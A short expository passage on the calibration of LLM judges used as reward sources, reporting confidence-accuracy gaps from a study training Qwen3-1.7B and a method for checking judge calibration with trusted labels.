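Calibration can survive some training even without a guarantee. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, against two judges and comparing the judges' scores with an answer key. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.4 percentage points for the judge designed to be calibrated and 14.1 for the other. Neither judge had seen the model's answers during calibration. The average reward from the judge designed to be calibrated never exceeded the model's true accuracy. The answer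 key made these errors easy to measure, but open-ended tasks have no such key.

For such tasks, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends using a small number of trusted labels to test whether the judge's calibration still holds for each new policy. This test can detect a drop below the promised agreement rate before anyone relies on the judge's verdicts, but only after the policy has trained against the judge.
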